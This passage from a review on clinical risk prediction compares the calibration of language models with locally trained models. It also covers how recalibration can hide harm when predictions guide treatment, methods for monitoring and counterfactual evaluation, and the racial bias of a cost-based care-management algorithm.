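| Summary only, second wording | 0.858 | 36% |
| Second wording, plus five random patients and their outcomes | 0.809 | 18% |
| Second wording, plus five similar patients and their outcomes | 0.818 | 18% |

Changing only the wording of the question halved the number of predicted deaths. Adding examples brought the number close to the true rate but made the ranking worse. The examples also reduced the Brier score from 0.227 to about 0.144, still slightly worse than the roughly 0.13 that a null model would score on these patients.

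Zhan and colleagues found that the model's risk estimate for a new patient depended partly on the number of deaths among the examples in the prompt. Even when they chose the examples at random, prompts with more deaths produced higher estimates.

For each cancer, the token-probability threshold that gave the highest accuracy was 99.8% or higher, compared with 50% for calibrated probabilities. A patient with a token probability of 99.8% therefore had a true risk of very roughly 50%.

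A commercial model that stated its probabilities had a similar problem. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers in Taiwan used the ChatGPT website in March 2026 to ask GPT-5.3 Instant for the risk of death of 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died. The model's AUC was between 0.86 and 0.87 for four prompts, compared with 0.913 for boosted trees trained on local patients.

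The researchers did not test calibration, but their published sensitivity and specificity allow a rough check. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.3 Instant gave about 237 patients a risk of 50% or more, and about 83 of them (35%) died. If the probabilities were right, at least half would have died. When the prompt included examples, all of them patients who had died, the model gave about 301 patients a risk of 50% or more, and 28% of them died. The boosted trees put about 67 patients above 50%, and 75% of them died.

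### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against locally trained models

An earlier comparison shows how much language models have improved at ranking patients by risk. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, could predict whether a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville would go home within 24 hours, and whether an emergency patient in Boston would go to intensive care within 24 hours.

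The researchers gave the language models data on 1,500 patients per task and asked for a prediction and the likelihood that it was correct. In a second round, the prompt also included five similar patients and their outcomes. The comparison model was a set of boosted trees trained on local data.

| | AUC, going home | Brier score, going home | AUC, intensive care | Brier score, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
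| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

The calibration curve of the boosted trees lay almost exactly on the diagonal, while those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were far from it. When predicting whether patients would go home, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without examples had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for giving every patient a probability of 50%.

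Brown and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, as Aikodon and colleagues did for FIRST-ICU. But GPT-3.5's low score of 0.060 for predicting intensive care admission mostly reflects how few emergency patients are admitted there, since its AUC of 0.517 means it could barely distinguish those patients from the rest.

The first task also favored the boosted trees. Its predictors included 15 features from logs of staff activity in the electronic record, which the researchers had selected because they helped a boosted-tree model. A general language model has little basis for judging what such features mean for a patient.

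Newer models rank patients better. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) predicted death in hospital from notes written in the first 24 hours. The AUC was 0.908 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.898 for GPT-5, compared with 0.880 for the best older language model trained on the task. When the models used tables of measurements instead of notes, locally trained models still did better if they had plenty of data.

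In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) predicted which emergency patients would return and be admitted within nine days of going home. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an AUC of 0.746 at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, compared with 0.723 for the best conventional model. At Vanderbilt, GPT-5 mini had an AUC of 0.789, compared with 0.799 for a logistic regression.

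Liu and colleagues did not evaluate calibration, although they suggest using the probabilities to sort patients into low, medium and high risk. Only about 1% of their patients had the event, but half the examples in their best prompt did. The results from the cancer patients suggest that such a prompt could make the probabilities far too high. According to *CURA* (2026), the vast majority of studies that use clinical language models for risk prediction mainly optimize and report discrimination rather than calibration.

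### Where stated risks came closer

Language models sometimes do better. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested a language model's predictions of a dangerous loss of blood flow in the brain after an aneurysm bursts. At three stages of care, the calibration intercepts were −0.04, −0.24 and −0.35, and the slopes were between 0.81 and 0.97. The published sensitivity, specificity and predictive value imply that about 30% of the patients had the complication. An outcome that common leaves less room for overestimation than a death rate of 2.6%. The model's Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.189 were modestly better than the null model's 0.21.

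Conventional models can also be badly calibrated. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* compared GPT and Gemini with two conventional models, logistic regression and boosted trees, in predicting which students would screen positive for depression. The calibration intercepts were −0.95 for GPT and −1.21 for Gemini, so both overestimated risk. Logistic regression was worse, at −1.39, while boosted trees had an intercept of 0.25. The logistic regression may have been trained on rebalanced data, because its slope was 0.96, and a large negative intercept with a slope near 1 is typical of such models.

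### Delphi-2M, a transformer trained on patient histories

The transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn from medical records instead of ordinary text. Such a model learns from real outcomes, so its predictions are directly linked to how often diseases occur.

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a model called Delphi-2M on the records of 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study of volunteers. The model treats each diagnosis like a word in a text and predicts which diagnosis comes next and when. It covers more than 1,000 diseases and death, and has 2.2 million parameters, far fewer than a general language model has.

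For each disease, the model produces a score whose exponential is a daily rate, λ. The probability of the disease within a year is

P = 1 − exp(−365.25 × λ)

A rate of 0.0001 per day, for example, gives a risk of 3.6%. In training, the model also learns the time T until a person's next event, with the loss

−ln(λ*) + λ* × T

where λ* is the sum of all the rates. For a group of people with the same history, this loss is lowest when λ* equals one divided by their average waiting time, which is the observed event rate. The training therefore pushes the predictions toward calibration in the UK Biobank, but not in other populations.

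Shmatko and colleagues tested calibration on 100,639 other UK Biobank participants in five-year age groups and found that the predicted rates closely matched the observed ones. They then tested the unchanged model on 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80.

| | UK Biobank | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC over diseases, one-year gap before the predicted year | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Calibration | Predicted rates close to observed rates | No result in the main text |

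The AUC was only slightly lower in Denmark, and diseases that were easy to predict in one country were mostly easy to predict in the other. The methods section describes a comparison of predicted and observed rates in ten groups, but the main text doesn't give the result for Denmark. The paper concludes that such models are largely applicable across national health systems. Its Danish results support this for ranking patients by risk, but not for the predicted rates.

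UK Biobank participants are healthier than the general population, so the model's predictions for Danes could be too low. They could also be too high, because the Danish diagnoses came from a hospital register. In the UK data, the model predicted rates of hospital-recorded diseases that were on average ten times higher for people who already had other hospital records, which partly reflects gaps in the data.

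The intensive care transformer TWICE made such an error: it ranked patients well in eICU but predicted too much ventilation.

In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a transformer trained on laboratory histories ranked patients by risk more accurately than boosted trees and logistic regression did. After researchers recalibrated all three separately for each diagnosis group, the models had the same calibration curves.

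### What local recalibration repairs

Recalibration can correct most of the calibration error when researchers fit and test it at the same hospital. Platt scaling reduced MedJev's ECE for death from 0.286 to 0.007, although the remaining error is still about a quarter of the average risk. In *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a language model's token probabilities for developing diabetes within a year averaged 21.3%, but the true rate was 6.0%. Platt scaling brought the predictions much closer to the true rate.

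A hospital needs far more than 50 labeled patients to calibrate risk predictions for a rare event. Lee and colleagues report that a few labeled patients are enough, since 50 of them reduced the ECE for death to about 0.03, but giving every patient a risk of 0% would give an ECE of 0.026. A random sample of 50 patients would contain one or two deaths on average, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none.

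Another approach is to have the language model handle the conversation and a conventional model estimate the risk. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes such a system for appendicitis in children. Its AUC was 0.982, but its calibration slope of 0.51 showed that its predictions were much too extreme, so it still needed recalibration.

A correction also applies only to the prompt and model version it was fitted to. If a hospital fitted one to the first wording in the cancer study and then switched to the second, the corrected risks would be wrong, even though the patients and the model were the same. A company can also update its model without the hospital knowing. Researchers testing GPT-5.3 Instant could not identify the exact version because the website did not display it.

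None of these studies tested whether a general language model, once recalibrated at one hospital, stays calibrated at another or after the model is updated. Lee and colleagues used only Boston patients, and Liu and colleagues studied two hospital systems but did not check calibration.

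## A calibrated model that can still harm patients

A model can harm patients even when its calibration curve lies on the diagonal. Recalibration fits the model to recorded outcomes, but once doctors use its predictions to choose treatments, those predictions influence the outcomes. The model can then look accurate because doctors acted on it. A model can also be well calibrated for an outcome that is a poor measure of what patients need.

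### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help.

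Suppose 1,000 patients have end-stage cancer, half with slow-growing tumors and half with fast-growing tumors. For patients with slow-growing tumors, survival is 60% with or without radiotherapy. For those with fast-growing tumors, it is 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. The predicted event is survival, not death.

| | Predicted survival, slow / fast | Actual survival, slow / fast | Survivors | AUC | O:E ratio |
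|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% | 500 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Model in use | 60% / 40% | 60% / 20% | 400 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Model in use, then recalibrated | 60% / 20% | 60% / 20% | 400 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Using the model costs 100 lives, and the AUC rises. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model had improved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a simple setting where the treatment, the outcome and the predictor each have two possible values. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted outcome in any group, the AUC cannot fall after the model goes into use, because treating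 only the group with the higher prediction keeps the gap in outcome probability between the groups at least as wide as before. The proof holds whether the model's AUC was good or poor at the start.

A rising AUC can also mean that the model helped patients. Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so if we know the old policy and whether the AUC rose or fell, we can tell if the model helped.

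| Who gets the treatment under the model | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

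The researchers offer this as a way to look back at a model that a hospital adopted without proper testing, and advise against relying on it for new models. In their simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the AUC of harmful models stayed the same or rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. They have no patient data showing how often this happens, but they point to a real policy of the same kind. Doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid intensive treatment of patients with a poor outlook.

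### Why calibration changes, and how recalibration hides it

Unlike the AUC, calibration got worse in the radiotherapy example. For any group of patients,

change in event rate = change in share treated × effect of treatment on the event rate

For the fast-growing tumors this is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.20) = −0.20. A model that was calibrated before use stays calibrated only if the product is zero in every group, which means that in each group either the treatment did not change or it had no effect on the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after use is useless for treatment decisions.

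That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem covers only the predicted outcome. If the hospital had withheld radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumors instead, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%. The model would have stayed calibrated, and 500 people would have avoided the side effects.

A hospital that finds an O:E ratio of 0.80 would probably suspect drift and recalibrate. The recalibrated model predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, and 20% of them survive (first table, third row). Its calibration is perfect and its AUC is higher than before anyone used it, but the same 100 people still die. The lower prediction also makes withholding radiotherapy look better justified.

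*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same loop with a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After being retrained on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. If ECMO improves, the hospital won't find out, because none of these patients receive it.

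Some predictions are impossible to check even when they do no harm. If doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis, and the patient would have died anyway, they can't learn from the death whether the prognosis was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts such cases as self-fulfilling prophecies for this reason. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction. If doctors always follow the model, there will be no such patients to learn from.

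### Warnings that prevent the event

A useful warning can make a model look less accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in ward patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and some patients never develop low blood pressure, so the model seems to have overestimated their risk.

Suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a risk of 40% and another 900 a risk of 5%. Without warnings, 85 patients (40 + 45) would have the event. If the warnings lead doctors to treat the 100 high-risk patients and treatment halves their risk, 65 would. The O:E ratio falls from 1 to 0.76 and the AUC from 0.70 to 0.61, although the model is unchanged and the treatment has prevented 20 events.

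Recalibrating to these data would lower the 40% prediction to 20%. If the hospital treats patients with a predicted risk of 30% or more, doctors would stop treating this group, and the number who have the event would return to 40 in 100. The next recalibration would raise the prediction back to 40%. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, warn of this problem in sepsis models, where a retrained model may link signs of high risk with good outcomes because patients with those signs got early treatment.

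In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the effect with a published model. They relabeled some flagged but untreated patients as treated, then removed the adverse outcome from some of those patients' records. The AUC fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, even though the model's predictions stayed the same.

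They also propose a correction. Let E be the model's effect on the overall event rate. Then

event rate among flagged patients without the model = observed rate − E / share flagged

In the sepsis example, warnings lowered the overall rate from 8.5% to 6.5%, so E is −0.02. The corrected rate is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, the risk the model had predicted. A hospital can't observe the 8.5%, so it has to calculate E from the share of patients who got extra treatment and the effect of that treatment on them. Here 10% of patients got extra treatment that cut their risk by 20 percentage points, so E is again −0.02.

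In simulations, the corrected sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value closely followed the true values. Ansari and colleagues also give a formula for the calibration curve but do not show results for it. The method needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, and it assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. That assumption fails if doctors also see the predicted probability and react to it, for example to a risk of 25%.

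### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Much of the confusion comes from predictions that are reported without the treatment they apply to. "A 12% risk" may mean the risk with no treatment, with usual care, or with one particular drug. A doctor deciding whether to start a statin needs the patient's risk without the statin.

The developers of QRISK, a British heart-risk model, left out people who were already taking statins. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* points out that this kind of exclusion does not deal with people who start the drug during follow-up. Suppose the untreated risk is 12%, a third of people soon start a statin, and the drug cuts their risk by a quarter. About 11% of the whole group will have an event. A model that predicts 11% is calibrated for this mix of treated and untreated people, but its prediction is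 lower than the untreated risk.

Checking predictions of untreated risk takes more than a normal calibration curve, because the untreated patients in a hospital's records are usually the healthier ones. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) defines the curve that a researcher should estimate as

P(Yᵃ = 1 | predicted risk)

where Yᵃ is the outcome a patient would have under treatment a. One way to estimate it is to weight each patient who received treatment a by one divided by the probability of receiving it.

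Suppose 200 patients have a predicted untreated risk of 30%. Half are severely ill, with a true untreated risk of 50%, and half are mildly ill, with a risk of 10%, so the prediction is right on average. Doctors treat 80 of the severely ill and 20 of the mildly ill. Among the 100 untreated patients, 10 of the severely ill and 8 of the mildly ill have the event. That is 18%, so the model seems to overestimate risk. But the 20 untreated severely ill patients represent all 100 severely ill patients, so each counts five times, and each of the 80 untreated mildly ill patients counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of events is 10 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 60 out of 200, or 30%, as predicted.

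The weights are right only if the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. If doctors treated patients who looked unwell but did not record how they looked, the corrected curve is wrong too, and no one can detect the error from the data. For every kind of patient, the method also needs some who received each treatment. Once the radiotherapy model is in use, no patient with a fast-growing tumor gets radiotherapy, so no weighting of the new data can recover the 40%. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) extends the approach to treatments that change over time, which requires repeated measurements of each patient.

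### Trials and treatment records

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomized trial the best test of a model that guides treatment. Researchers randomly assign doctors to work with or without the model, then compare outcomes between the two groups of patients. A trial of the radiotherapy model would find 40% survival with it and 50% without it, whatever its AUC. About 400 patients per group would usually be enough to detect that difference. Detecting the sepsis model's effect, 6.5% against 8.5%, would take about 2,700 per group. Both trials would need more patients in practice, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

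Trials are slow and expensive, and Fosset and colleagues add that a model may be out of date by the time its trial ends. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction is cheaper but can't separate the model's effect from that of other changes over the same period. Hospitals could also hide predictions for a random sample of patients and use those patients to keep measuring the model's true accuracy. Ansari and colleagues object that this becomes hard to defend once doctors rely on the model.

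Without a trial, researchers need records of what doctors did with the predictions. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things that hospital records often combine: whether the recommendation was part of the decision, what it was, what the doctor decided, and what treatment the patient received. If a flagged patient got no fluids, the doctor may have disagreed with the model, or the order may never have been carried out. If the patient did get fluids, the doctor might have given them even without the recommendation.

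Even a complete count of how often doctors follow a model is not enough to tell whether using it helps or harms patients. Doctors who overrule it for 20% of patients could be correcting its mistakes about the sickest or ignoring good warnings about them.

### What ordinary models and monitoring can still do

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reject the claim that risk models that ignore cause and effect are futile or harmful. They argue that a model of risk under current care can identify people who are likely to do badly despite that care, so that doctors can offer them more help. Their example is OxMIV, which estimates the one-year risk of violent offending in people with severe mental illness, so that services can offer closer follow-up or treatment for substance misuse. They also note that predictions under a stated treatment rest on strong, untestable assumptions.

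This argument is convincing when a model is used to give patients extra help that works about equally well, in relative terms, for everyone. Statins are an example, and people at higher risk gain more from them. The argument is much weaker when a hospital uses predictions to take treatment away. A patient's poor outlook does not show that treatment is useless, and using the radiotherapy model to withhold treatment wrongly assumes that it does.

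Ordinary monitoring is still partly useful. If doctors respond only to alerts, the model does not affect patients below the alert threshold, so their part of the calibration curve is still a fair test. In the sepsis example, 5% of the 900 patients without a warning still have the event. Successful prevention is a likely explanation if their part of the curve stays on the diagonal, the part above the threshold falls below the diagonal, flagged patients are receiving more treatment, and total events have dropped. If the whole curve moves, drift is more likely.

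The cumulative sum charts described earlier for detecting drift can also account for treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) applied one to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, and the chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Ansari and colleagues, simulations suggest that this method detects problems less well the more doctors trust the model, which is also when treatment distorts the data most.

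### Calibrated for cost but not for illness

A model can also harm patients if its developers chose the wrong outcome to predict, such as whether patients received a treatment rather than whether they needed it. The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programs, which offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients but understated how ill Black patients were.

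The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the program, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

| At the same score | Black patients | White patients |
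|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm's scores were nearly as well calibrated to cost for Black patients as for white patients, but they were not equally well calibrated to illness. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes and anemia than white patients. This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the spending gap to obstacles such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust.

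Accurate cost predictions are unfair here because Black patients have more conditions than white patients with the same predicted cost. If care costs $2,000 per condition for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients, a correct prediction of $8,000 means four conditions for a white patient and five for a Black patient. Recalibrating each group to its own costs would not help, since the predictions already match the costs. The problem appears only when someone plots a different outcome, such as the number of conditions, against the score.

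The comparison may understate the difference, because doctors can record only the conditions they find, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9). The laboratory results depend less on diagnoses, and they show a difference in the same direction.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the disparity and does not forecast what a better algorithm would achieve. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Doctors' judgment corrected little of the disparity,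 since 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients nationally and found the same bias, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicts a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, or 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original study covered one algorithm at one center, so the national result matters. Other tools may share the fault, because an industry evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms of this type judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

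According to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in 2020 to review health algorithms that use race and ethnicity. The care-management algorithm did not use race, so a review limited to algorithms that do would have missed it. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that there is still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use treat groups unequally.
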